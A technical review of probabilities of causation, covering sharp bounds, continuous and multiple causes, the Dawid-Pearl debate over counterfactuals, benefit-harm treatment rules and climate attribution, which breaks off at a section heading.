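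Shu, Wang and Li avoided the program in 2026 by deriving formulas for the bounds. They proved that the formulas are valid for any number of values, n, but checked sharpness only for n = 3 and n = 4. In October 2026, Shu and Li (2026) proved in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that the formulas are sharp in every "dimension", meaning for every n. There is still only one cause and one outcome.

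The many-valued PNS is the probability that a person would have outcome y_1 under treatment x_1, y_2 under x_2, and so on up to y_k under x_k. For each j from 1 to k, let a_j be the rate of y_j if everyone received x_j, b_j the observed share of people with both x_j and y_j, and c_j the observed share who received x_j. PNS is then at most the smallest of:

- the sum of b_1 to b_k, plus the share of people who received any other treatment
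- the smallest a_j
- for any set of m treatments among the k, with m at least 2, the sum of their (a_j − b_j) divided by m − 1

The first limit holds because someone who received x_j and did not have y_j cannot fit the pattern, and the second because a pattern cannot be more common than its rarest part. For the third, a_j − b_j is the share of people who would have y_j under x_j but received something else, which gives m groups, one for each j. Anyone who fits the pattern received only one treatment, so they belong to at least m − 1 of these groups and are counted at least m − 1 times when the shares are added.

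PNS is at least the largest of:

- zero
- the sum of a_1 to a_k, minus (k − 1)
- for any i from 1 to k, b_i plus the sum of (a_j + c_j − b_j) over the other treatments, minus (k − 1)

To prove sharpness, Shu and Li group people by which of the k requirements they would meet, which reduces the n^n·n unknowns to 2^k·n. They then construct a population that reaches the upper bound. The lower bound is harder, because separating two requirements among people who received one treatment may force them to overlap among people who received another. Shu and Li treat this as sending as much probability as possible through a network without overlap. By a classical theorem, the greatest possible flow equals the capacity of the network's narrowest bottleneck, and only k + 2 of the 2^k candidate bottlenecks need to be checked. Their general formula also covers PN and every other probability of causation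 for one discrete cause and one discrete outcome, given trial and observational data.

Sharp bounds can still be wide. Shu and colleagues invent a company that sells a drug to prevent diabetes. They ask how many people would stay free of diabetes with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes with no use:

| Family history of diabetes | Share of population | No diabetes, regular use | Prediabetes, occasional use | Diabetes, no use |
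|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | 40% | 77% | 93% | 3% |
| Second-degree relative only | 20% | 3% | 83% | 93% |
| First-degree relative | 40% | 80% | 3% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 63% | 55% | 56% |

All three rates exceed one half in the whole population, and the company cites them as evidence that the drug works. Bounds that ignore family history allow up to 55.1% of people to fit the pattern. But each family-history stratum has one response that only one person in thirty would show, so at most 3.3% of people can fit the pattern. The example assumes that family history accounts for all the confounding.

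### Outcomes on a scale

For a yes-or-no outcome without confounding, monotonicity determines PN exactly. With more levels, it does not determine how far the outcome would have moved. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2025) covers ordinal outcomes, which have ordered levels such as low, middle and high income. PN for level y is the probability that someone who had the cause and reached level y would have been at a lower level without the cause. Instead of monotonicity, the paper assumes a "monotonic incremental treatment effect", meaning that the cause either leaves the outcome unchanged or raises it by exactly one level.

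Suppose a randomised trial of job training finds that 20% of trained people have low incomes, 50% middle and 30% high, compared with 30%, 50% and 20% of untrained people. Training raises the share on high incomes by 10 points. If training never lowers anyone's income level and raises it by at most one, those people all moved up from the middle, so PN for a high income is 10/30, or one third. Training also raises the share on middle incomes or better by 10 points, so PN for a middle income is 10/50, or 0.2. Data would refute the assumption if training raised the share on high incomes by more than the share on middle incomes without training, because some people must then have jumped two levels.

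*Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2025) also studied real job training. It reports that training raised incomes in the population, but that most people who earned a high income after training would probably have earned one without it.

A continuous scale has no steps to count, so Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, use two thresholds. Their general probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would have been below c0 without the cause, given that the cause was present and the outcome was at least c1. In their example, the cause is abstaining from smoking during pregnancy, the outcome is birth weight, c0 is 2,500 grams and c1 is 3,000 grams. The probability of necessity is then the probability that a non-smoker's baby who weighed at least 3,000 grams would have weighed less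 than 2,500 grams if the mother had smoked.

If the two thresholds were equal, the outcome would be binary and monotonicity would determine the answer. When c1 is higher, monotonicity implies only that smoking would not have made the baby heavier, so a baby of 3,100 grams might have weighed 3,050 or 2,400 grams if the mother had smoked.

Chaoge and colleagues therefore restrict how strongly the two potential outcomes depend on each other. They use a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one. Their main choice, the Gaussian copula, has a single correlation, which cannot be estimated from the data, but an expert may be able to limit its range. For example, a mother's genes and general health probably affect her baby's weight in the same direction whether or not she smokes, so the correlation is unlikely to be negative.

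They applied the method to 4,642 births in Pennsylvania and averaged the bounds over the mothers' characteristics. The interval for not smoking is 6.3% to 14.3% with no restriction on how the potential outcomes are related. Assuming monotonicity lowers the upper end to 8.8%, while assuming a non-negative correlation instead lowers it to 9.7%. For not drinking alcohol, the unrestricted interval is 1.5% to 4.5%.

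Stronger restrictions are risky. Chaoge and colleagues simulated nine settings, three of which followed a Gaussian copula, and concluded that the method is fairly robust. But their narrow intervals based on assumed expert knowledge missed the true average in all nine, even where the Gaussian copula was correct. The intervals that assumed only a non-negative correlation missed it once, by a small margin.

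In *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes*, Luo, Yixuan and colleagues (2025) get exact values for several causes by making a stronger assumption. Besides monotonicity and assumptions about confounding, they assume "perfect positive rank", meaning that someone whose outcome ranks in the top tenth with the cause would also rank there without it.

### Several causes at once

In 2023, Lu, Geng and colleagues introduced posterior causal effects for cases with several possible causes. "Posterior" means that the effect is conditional on all the evidence about the case, including its other exposures and the outcome. The posterior total effect of one cause is the average difference it made to the outcome in cases with the same evidence. A posterior direct effect leaves out any part of that difference that passed through the other causes. When there is a single yes-or-no cause and the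 evidence is that both cause and outcome occurred, the posterior total effect is PN.

PN for one exposure can depend on a person's other exposures. A screening programme in Telemark, Norway, in 1982 and 1983 recorded men's smoking, asbestos exposure and lung cancer. The lung cancer rate was 0.12% among men with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If there is no confounding and neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer, PN for smoking is 87% (1 − 0.12/0.95) for a man with lung cancer who smoked but never worked with asbestos and 85% (1 − 0.67/4.51) for a man with lung cancer who had both exposures, for whom PN for asbestos is 79%.

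These last two figures add up to 164%, because many of the cancers needed both exposures. A court cannot order two companies to pay 164% of the damages. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a rule for dividing responsibility within each response type, then average the shares over the types the patient might belong to.

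Two yes-or-no causes give four combinations of exposures, and so 16 response types. If neither cause ever prevents the outcome, six remain, and one of these, the men who never develop cancer, does not fit a man who has it. The table shows the possible shares of the other five among men with both exposures and lung cancer, and a rule that divides responsibility equally between active causes:

| When cancer would occur | Share of these patients | Smoking's responsibility | Asbestos's responsibility |
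|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 50% | 50% |
| With smoking, regardless of asbestos | 6.2–18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| With asbestos, regardless of smoking | 0–12.2% | 0% | 100% |
| With either exposure | 0–12.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

The data do not fix the shares of the first four types, but they do fix the average responsibility, at 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos and 2.7% for background causes. This is because the four shares can only change together. If the "both" and "either" types each gain one patient, the two single-cause types each lose one. Smoking is then half responsible for two more patients and fully responsible for one fewer, so its total responsibility stays the same. The same is true of asbestos.

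The result depends heavily on the rule. Luo and colleagues also try one that assigns more responsibility to asbestos, on the grounds that a negligent employer is more to blame than a smoker, and the share for asbestos rises to between 56.2% and 57.4%. Under another rule, that accounts for the patient's own vulnerability, it falls to 30.1%, and background causes receive 37.4%. The choice of rule therefore changes the share by 27 percentage points, compared with about one point of uncertainty from the data. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to the legal or scientific context. A court might not divide responsibility at all. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully responsible for a case of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, although exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%.

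*Assessing Interactive Causes* tries to estimate the share of each type. It adds a second outcome, such as body weight, and assumes that this outcome follows a different normal distribution in each type. An algorithm then separates the mixture into its components. Among men with both exposures and lung cancer, the method estimates that 71% of the cancers required both exposures. But the body weights were simulated, so this figure illustrates the method and adds no evidence about asbestos.

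### How much data the bounds need

All these calculations treat the rates as exact. In Telemark, only five of the 749 non-smokers who had worked with asbestos developed lung cancer. With three more cases, asbestos would have borne the larger share under the equal rule. The Utah fallout study included only 46 leukaemia deaths, so its lower bound on PN, 0.375, has a 95% confidence interval from below zero to 0.66 under the standard formula for the uncertainty of a relative risk. For a rare disease, precision depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of people. For the headache drug, where the outcome is common, about 1,500 people in each arm would be enough to estimate the lower bound of one third to within five percentage points.

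Using covariates can also bias the estimated bounds. The lower bound adds up the strata where the treatment raises the outcome rate and counts the others as zero. If the true effect in a stratum is close to zero, chance will sometimes make it look positive, and these errors don't cancel out because negative estimates count as zero. The estimated lower bound then tends to be too high and the upper bound too low. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with a "margin condition", which limits how many people can be in such strata. Very fine strata make the condition less plausible, while coarse ones discard information that might have narrowed the interval.

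In their simulations, the average 95% confidence interval for PN was 0.39 wide with 500 people and 0.30 with 2,000. Random error normally halves when the sample quadruples, so these figures imply that about 0.21 of the width would remain however large the study. Methods that assumed monotonicity gave narrower intervals, 0.25 to 0.27 wide with 500 people and 0.13 to 0.14 with 2,000. But those intervals contained the true PN in at most one run in a thousand, because the simulated treatment prevented the outcome in some people, which violates monotonicity.

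Zhang and colleagues also analysed a trial in which 233 patients had gargled with either licorice or sugar water before a breathing tube was inserted. They asked what share of the sore throats after sugar water would not have occurred with licorice. Ninety minutes after the patients arrived in the recovery unit, the estimated lower bound was 0.71 without covariates and 0.73 with them, and the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1. So more than half of these sore throats were probably due to gargling with sugar water instead of licorice. At the two other measurement times, the interval included values below one half. Covariates narrowed the bounds by 4% to 9%, much less than in the invented example with younger and older people.

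Tian and Wu (2024), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*, derive the most precise estimators under each of two assumptions that give a single value. The first is monotonicity. The second is that a person's two potential outcomes are independent once the covariates are known, which allows an even smaller random error. The two assumptions can give very different answers. For the headache drug with no covariates, PN is one third under monotonicity and 0.6 under independence, and the trial data are consistent with both assumptions.

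### Why the count rules out pixels and words

Each yes-or-no cause that researchers add doubles the number of combinations of exposures. A response type has to list an outcome for every combination, so k causes have 2^(2^k) types:

| Yes-or-no causes | Combinations | Response types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, or about 10^308 |

Monotonicity reduces the 256 types for three causes to 20, but it makes little sense for pixels or words. Darkening a pixel may make one picture look more like a dog and another less like one, and the word "not" can likewise have opposite effects in different phrases.

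Shu and Li's formula does not require listing the types. Ten yes-or-no causes can be treated as one cause with 1,024 values, and the formula then bounds PN for any combination compared with any other. But the data must still contain those combinations often enough. Suppose one exact image with the label "dog" makes up a millionth of a collection, and confounding is possible. The lower bound on PN for that image compared with a second image is zero unless the second image would produce the label "dog" in fewer than about one case in a million. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 yes-or-no causes and 2^784 possible versions, so almost every version is missing from any collection.

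## The dispute over whether the counterfactual has a definite probability, 2000 to 2026

Every bound so far assumes a definite answer to whether Ann, who took the aspirin and recovered, would have recovered without it. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe such an outcome or check the assumptions researchers make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs only the recovery rates with and without it, so Dawid considered counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting effects, and potentially misleading.

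Dawid also doubts that potential outcomes exist. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that one person can have two potential outcomes only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix everything that follows. Even then, it is hard to allow for events after the treatment. If road works start outside Ann's window an hour after she takes the pill, they may determine whether her headache goes away.

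Dawid continued to work on the question "did the aspirin help?". In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) call it problematic to estimate how the two outcomes are related, but accept that researchers may be able to assess each outcome's rate separately and so put bounds on PN. Dawid objects to any claim more precise than those bounds. In their work on mediators, Dawid and colleagues write that when the interval is wide, a claim about what caused an outcome reflects prior beliefs about causal processes that the data do not justify.

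### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law. The law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Pearl likewise derived response types by treating the outcome as a function of the treatment and everything else that might affect it, y = f(x, u). For any fixed u, a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome can be related in only four ways, which are the four response types. Since u includes events after the treatment, such as the road works, Ann's type is not fixed at birth. The argument still requires determinism, which Pearl thought only quantum phenomena might contradict.

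Pearl also thought that Dawid's warning was self-defeating, because a wrong assumption does no harm if the conclusion drawn from it has no practical consequences, and any consequences it does have can be used to test it. For aspirin, he proposed following the same people through many headaches to see whether those whom aspirin had helped once were more likely than average to benefit again.

Suppose researchers ran such a test with the drug that raised recovery from 40% to 60%. They take people who recovered with the drug, withhold it at the next headache, and count how many fail to recover. If response types are permanent, one third will fail to recover in population A, where the drug harms nobody, and all will in population B, where it harms 40%. These fractions equal PN in each population. But if each person's type in population A were drawn again at random for every headache, 60% would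 fail to recover the second time, while PN at each headache would still be one third. The test therefore measures PN only if people's types last. Pearl stated this condition and called it testable in principle.

Dawid and Senn doubt that individual effects are stable over time. They cite a study by Shumaker and Metzler, who gave each volunteer each of two formulations of a drug twice. The study found no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person, and the average difference over all volunteers was a better guide to the difference for an individual than that individual's own results. Nobody can repeat such an experiment on a patient who has died. A verdict against a drug's maker has large consequences, but nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the patient would have lived without the drug.

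Pearl's other argument was that people need the quantity. He challenged Dawid to even express "did the aspirin help?" without counterfactuals, and compared a language that cannot express it to an arithmetic that bans division to avoid dividing by zero. Courts ask this kind of question in every case about a past injury. In *Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes*, Pearl (2015) shows that trial and observational data together can sometimes bound PN tightly enough to meet a legal standard, as they did for Mr. A. In *On the Causes of Effects*, Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2015) replied that the question raises a practical challenge for trial courts and a theoretical one for statistics.

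Dawid, Humphreys and Musio tested how informative the bounds are under conditions that ought to be favourable. In their example of the medicine for schoolchildren, PN for a healthy, treated child is at least 0.5. They then supposed that the medicine works through a single chain of steps, that researchers know the probabilities at every step, and that every step went as expected in this child. Even with arbitrarily many similar steps, the lower bound rises only to 0.58, because more steps make each link more certain but also add places where the chain might have broken.

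The highest lower bound any chain could give in this example is two thirds. A chain gives this bound when a prescription is the only way to get the medicine, the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise be ill, and the child is known to have taken it. However, evidence can rule out causation. If the medicine could have helped the child only by being taken, and the child did not take it, PN is 0.

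### Weighing benefit against harm

In 2023, Scott Mueller and Pearl extended the argument from verdicts to prescriptions. They proposed that doctors consider the probability of benefit, which is PNS when y is recovery, and the probability of harm, which is the share of people who would recover only without the treatment. The average effect is the first minus the second. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe the proposal as a generalisation of the standard rule in medicine, with extra weight on harm to reflect the maxim "first do no harm". The rule is to treat when

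P(benefit) > w × P(harm)

where w is the number of benefits needed to justify one harm. If w is 1, this is the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive.

In Mueller and Pearl's example, 49% of patients in a trial recover from a deadly disease with treatment and 21% without it. These rates are the same for men and women, and they allow a probability of harm anywhere from 0 to 21%. In a second study, patients choose whether to take the treatment, and the results differ by sex. Adding those data narrows Tian and Pearl's bounds to single values. The treatment harms no women and benefits 28% of them, but it harms 21% of men and benefits 49%.

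The exact values arise because the invented data contain certainties. Among the men, 70% chose treatment. The trial shows that 21% of all men would recover untreated, and the men who declined treatment and recovered already make up 21%. So no man who would choose treatment can recover without it. The same reasoning fills in the rest of the table:

| Men who would | Share | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
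|---|---|---|---|
| Choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Decline treatment | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All men | 100% | 49% | 21% |

Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who does not know which group a man belongs to. With w = 3, the doctor would not treat him, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21. If doctors did this for every such man, 21% would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could regard this as ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, make the more general point that when the outcome is death, a rule based on counterfactuals will usually lead to more deaths than one based on average effects.

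The decision in the example depends on the weight. With w = 2, which Mueller and Pearl had used in an earlier example, the doctor would treat. But with any weight above 1, the doctor will sometimes withhold a treatment that saves lives on balance. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one may accept this. Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the rule then needs a default option. In the example the default is no treatment. If treatment were already standard care, withdrawing it would benefit 21% of men and harm 49%, so with the same weight of 3 the doctor would keep treating them all.

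Mueller and Pearl also claimed that only a counterfactual analysis could detect the harm to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, disagree, because the table above contains only recovery rates and still shows that treatment is harmful on average to the men who would decline it. A doctor who asked the men what they wanted, and did it, would see 70% recover and would not need to think about response types.

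Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the data imply a treatment harms somebody if and only if they imply that it lowers the average recovery rate among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. This is because Tian and Pearl's lower bound, applied to harm, adds up the net harm in these two groups and counts a group with a net benefit as zero. The proof settles the dispute over detecting harm, but not over how to weigh it when a man's preference is unknown.

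Dawid had once compared response types to an "imaginary can-opener", useless unless some real variable corresponds to them. In this example, the men's preference is almost such a variable. Dawid and Senn show that a single value for harm always requires that, in each preference group, at least one of the two options make recovery either certain or impossible. They call the simplest version of this condition "a most unusual state of affairs".

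Their practical objection also applies to Mr. A's case. Combining a trial with observational data requires both to describe the same kind of people. In a trial called TARGET, some centres compared the arthritis drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and the results for lumiracoxib differed too. A trial and an observational study will usually be less alike than the two parts of TARGET were.

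### If outcomes are partly random

Dawid rejects response types because they require determinism, and Pearl accepts determinism to keep them. More recent work keeps counterfactuals but lets the outcome remain random even after all its causes are fixed. Sander Beckers developed such models in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). In these models, whatever happened under the actual causes stays as it was. If a cause is changed, the outcome is drawn again, with the probability that belongs to the new causes. The two potential outcomes are therefore independent once all the causes of the outcome are given. With no hidden variables,

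PN = P(y'|x')

PS = P(y|x)

PNS = P(y|x) · P(y'|x')

For the headache drug, PN is 0.6 and PNS is 0.36, compared with one third and 0.2 under monotonicity.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, reached the same formulas without claiming that nature is random. They assume that the outcomes of a variable under different settings of its direct causes are independent. They consider this reasonable if researchers can observe all the direct causes and these screen the outcome off from everything else. When the outcome has other direct causes, c, they use

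PN = Σ P(c | x, y) · P(y' | x', c)

For each value of c, they take the failure rate without x, then average these rates over people who had both x and y. All the terms come from observational data.

This result is much stronger than Tian and Pearl's intervals, so it must depend heavily on the independence assumption. One way to test the assumption is to apply it to a drug that does nothing, so that 40% of people recover with or without it. PN is 0.6 if the model still lists the drug as a cause, because changing whether someone takes it triggers a new draw, and 0 if the model leaves the drug out, because nothing triggers a new draw. A drug that raised recovery by a thousandth of a percentage point would also have a PN of 0.6.

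The formula gives even stranger results for a rare disease. Almost none of the Utah children with low exposure to fallout died of leukaemia. If exposure were the only recorded cause, PN for an exposed child who died would be above 0.999 whatever the relative risk, so every such child's family would win its case. Galhotra and Halpern's condition rules out this use of the formula because nobody has measured all the causes of leukaemia.

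Leaving out a cause can change the answer in either direction. Suppose half of the people in the headache trial have mild headaches and half have severe ones. With the drug, 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe cases recover. Without it, 70% and 10% do. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but three quarters of those who recover with the drug had mild headaches, so

PN = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45

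Suppose instead that the drug raises recovery from 5% to 95% in one half of the population and lowers it from 75% to 25% in the other half. The overall rates are again 60% and 40%, but PN is about 0.8. Pearl's coin bet is a more extreme example, because a win looks random to someone who does not know about the coin, whatever the gambler calls. The formula therefore gives a PN of one half, while the true value is 1 under the honest rule and 0 if the bookie pays out only on heads.

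The formula therefore requires researchers to know every cause that the two potential outcomes share. Data cannot confirm that they do, because variation from an unmeasured cause can look like pure chance. The assumption is easier to defend where someone built the source of randomness, as with a language model that draws each word at random, though even there someone could repeat the same draw. In medicine, the formula replaces one assumption that data cannot confirm, about response types, with another, that no cause is missing.

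### What randomness adds to the bounds

Watson and Beckers studied cases where some causes remain hidden. For each state of the hidden causes, a is the probability of getting the treatment, b is the probability of the outcome with the treatment, and c is the probability of the outcome without it. PNS is the average of b(1 − c) over all hidden states. PN is the average of ab(1 − c), divided by P(x, y).

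Watson and Beckers first show that allowing randomness, without further assumptions, leaves the old bounds unchanged and still sharp. They call this inheritance. Any random model implies values for Tian and Pearl's eight proportions, and a deterministic model can reproduce them by giving each person a fixed response type in those proportions. Conversely, a deterministic model is a random model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A judge or doctor who relies only on the old bounds therefore need not decide whether nature is deterministic.

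Some assumptions make sense only in random models, and Watson and Beckers derive sharp bounds under three of them.

The margin condition requires that no hidden state makes the treatment or the outcome nearly certain. Each of the three probabilities must lie between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a margin the researcher can set separately for each.

Soft exogeneity limits confounding without ruling it out. In every hidden state, the chance of getting the treatment must be within δ of the average chance. The treatment is as good as randomised if δ is 0, and the condition has no effect if δ is large.

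Stochastic monotonicity requires that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of the outcome, so b is at least c in every hidden state. Classical monotonicity is much stricter in a random model, because it requires that in every hidden state the outcome is either certain with the treatment or impossible without it.

Their theorems give the following values of PN for the headache trial. Soft exogeneity adds nothing here, because the trial was randomised.

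| Assumption | PN |
|---|---|
| Randomisation only | 0.33 to 1 |
| Margin of 0.1 for recovery | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| Margin of 0.3 for recovery | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Margin of 0.4 for recovery | 0.6 |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Classical monotonicity | 0.33 |

As the margin grows, the interval shrinks from Tian and Pearl's bounds to the single value that independence gives. At a margin of 0.4, everyone must have the same 60% chance of recovery with the drug and the same 40% chance without it, so no hidden differences remain.

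Under stochastic monotonicity, the lower bound is the classical value, and the upper bound is higher. In the case that reaches the upper bound, 20% of people recover only with the drug, and the other 80% have an even chance of recovery with or without it. For this second group, the outcomes with and without the drug are independent draws, so a quarter count as helped because they recover in the first draw but not the second, and another quarter count as harmed because the reverse happens. Anyone who thinks a drug cannot have cured a patient whose chances it didn't change will find the upper bound too high.

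The only test that can refute stochastic monotonicity from data is the one Tian and Pearl derived for classical monotonicity, which is a stronger assumption. Data can therefore never show that the stochastic version holds and the classical version fails.

### Back to the treatment decision

Dawid and Senn had complained that the probabilities of benefit and harm usually remain unknown, and that the rule is therefore of little use. Watson and Beckers answer that the rule does not need exact values. Benefit exceeds harm by the average effect, so with a weight of 3 the rule favours treatment whenever harm is below half that effect. In the example with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the effect is 28 points, so harm must be below 14%. Dawid and Senn had used one set of observational data, in which harm could be anything from 0 to 12%, to show that harm remained unknown. Watson and Beckers point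 out that even the upper limit is low enough to justify treatment.

They then invent harder data. In the second study, 28% of all patients take the treatment and recover, 42% take it and do not recover, 14% decline it and recover, and 16% decline it and do not recover.

| Evidence and assumptions | Benefit | Harm | Decision if w = 3 | Treat for w up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 28–49% | 0–21% | undecided | 2.33 |
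| Trial and observational data | 28–44% | 0–16% | undecided | 2.75 |
| Both, with stochastic monotonicity | 28–39.5% | 0–11.5% | treat | 3.44 |
| Both, with classical monotonicity | 28% | 0% | treat | any |

Assuming stochastic monotonicity settles a decision that the data alone leave open, and the assumption does not require anyone's outcome to be certain. If the average effect had been above one third, the trial and this assumption would have been enough without observational data.

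This answers the complaint about usefulness but not the ethical objection, which Watson and Beckers set aside. Under the standard rule, a doctor treats in every row of the table, because 49% is more than 21%. To reach the same decision, a doctor who puts extra weight on harm needs a second study and an assumption that data can refute but not confirm. The weight also means something different in a random model, where almost every treatment has some probability of harm, including treatments that improve everyone's chances. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm from an ineffective treatment as a reference point. For a disease with a 40% recovery rate with or without treatment, that would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

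### How much narrower, and at what risk

Watson and Beckers measured the gains on two real datasets, which they altered so that they knew the true answers. The first, Adult, has records on 48,842 people. They fitted a model of how a bachelor's degree affects the chance of earning more than $50,000, with age (split at 45) as the only common cause. Then they hid age, which created confounding. At the largest margin that held in their model, 0.122, the interval for PN was 0.069 wide, compared with 0.344 without the margin condition. The interval for PS was 0.034 wide instead of 0.190, and the one for PNS was 0.030 wide instead of 0.161.

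Watson and Beckers acknowledge that these reductions of about 80% are optimistic. Age above or below 45 is a crude description of a person. If the hidden causes also included occupation and family wealth, some people's chances would be closer to 0 or 1, and the true margin would be smaller.

The second dataset, JOBS II, comes from a randomised trial in Michigan that offered unemployed workers a job-search programme. Watson and Beckers studied the programme's effect on symptoms of depression and hid the workers' depression levels from the start of the trial. Without further assumptions, the intervals for PN and PS covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Soft exogeneity with the true δ of about 0.0125 narrowed all three intervals by about 40%. In 18 simulated populations, the median reduction in interval width was 44% to 46% under the margin condition and 24% to 32% under soft exogeneity.

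All these figures use the true value of ε or δ, which a researcher with real data would not know. Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong value can produce bounds that exclude the true answer. Their tests reject a value only if no model with that value is consistent with the data. In the Adult data, the true margin is 0.122, but margins up to about 0.159 pass the test, so a researcher could choose one that is too large and get an interval that is too narrow.

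The headache trial is worse in this respect, since every margin up to 0.4 is consistent with its data. If population A is the true one, PN is one third, but a margin of only 0.1 gives an interval that starts at 0.45. A larger trial would not reveal the mistake. Watson and Beckers recommend choosing cautious values based on background knowledge, or reporting the bounds for a range of values so that readers can see how much the bounds depend on the choice.

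## When the effect is high-dimensional: climate records in 2017, notes and images in 2026

The outcomes so far have been events, such as a recovery, or single measurements, such as a baby's weight. A century of temperature records contains a number for every region and decade, and no simulated climate would reproduce all of them exactly, with or without human influence. If y means "exactly this record", then P(y_x) and P(y_x') are both zero, and so is PNS, however strong the human influence is.

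*DADA* (2015), a paper on attributing weather events, shows that PN for an exactly specified state can still be positive, because it depends on how many times more likely that state is in one world than in the other. PS for such a state is always zero, because many factors have to combine to produce it, so each may be necessary but none is sufficient.

Researchers who want a useful PS or PNS therefore replace the record with a broader event. They usually compute an index, a single number such as the average summer temperature, and count the event as having occurred if the index exceeds a threshold. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) still defines PN, PS and PNS this way. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) notes that even heatwaves have no universally agreed definition, and counts one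 when temperatures stay unusually high for at least three days across at least 60% of a region. *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026) instead keeps the exact observed state and compares its likelihood under two scenarios.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose that simulated warming trends follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 without human influence and on 4 with it, and that the observed trend is slightly above 4. All three events below have then occurred. If there is no confounding and human influence never prevents warming, their probabilities of causation are:

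| Event | Probability with human influence | Probability without | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of at least 0 | 99.997% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| Trend of at least 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Trend of at least 4 | 50% | 0.003% | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the threshold is low, the event often happens anyway, so human influence is sufficient for it but not very necessary. If the threshold is high, the event almost never happens without human influence but often fails to happen with it, so human influence is necessary but not very sufficient. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, found the same pattern in real temperature data. They chose the threshold between these extremes that maximises PNS and got a value of 0.95 for the global warming trend.

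Hannart and Naveau recommend PNS for long-term changes because a high PNS implies that both PN and PS are high. For the Argentinian heatwave of December 2013, the same procedure would have lowered the threshold until the event was no longer extreme, and PNS would still have been only 0.35. They therefore use PN for extreme events and set the threshold at the observed value. Climate scientists already calculated this number, which they called the "fraction of attributable risk" and epidemiologists call the excess risk ratio.

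### Choosing the index as well

"Global warming" at least suggests which index to use. If the question is what caused a whole record of temperatures, there are countless candidates. Hannart and Naveau choose the index and the threshold together. Write R for the record, r for its observed value, φ for an index and u for a threshold. They look for the φ and u that maximise

PNS = P(φ(R_x) ≥ u) − P(φ(R_x') ≥ u), with u < φ(r)

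The condition u < φ(r) ensures that the chosen event actually occurred.

Their record has 54 numbers, the average temperatures of six regions in each of nine decades from 1910 to 2000, measured relative to the first decade of the century. A French climate model, IPSL-CM5A-LR, was run with all influences on the climate and with natural ones alone. Averaging each set of simulations gives the expected record, μ with human influence and μ' without it.

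Real records scatter around these averages. Hannart and Naveau describe the scatter by a covariance matrix, Σ, which gives the variance of each of the 54 numbers and how they vary together. It is the sum of four parts:

Σ = natural variability + model error + measurement error + sampling error

They estimate natural variability from a 1,000-year simulation of the preindustrial climate, split into ten centuries. Sampling error arises because they average only a few simulations. To allow for the uncertainty in the estimated variability, they use a Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than a normal distribution.

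For model error, they assume the simulator gets the pattern of each response right but may get its size wrong. They multiply each response by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation ω. If ω is 0.2 and the simulator predicts one degree of warming from human influence in some region, the true response might typically be 0.2 degrees higher or lower. In the world without human influence, they leave out the error in the human response, because there is no such response. They choose ω and the size of the measurement error to fit the observed record.

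If Σ is roughly the same in both worlds and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the best linear index is

φ(R) = (μ − μ')ᵀ Σ⁻¹ R

The index gives most weight to features of the record that differ greatly between the worlds and vary little within each. This formula is linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to sort observations into two classes. Finding the index is a sorting problem. If someone drew records equally often from both worlds and guessed "human influence" whenever the index exceeded the threshold, the share of correct guesses would be (1 + PNS)/2.

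### The result for twentieth-century temperatures

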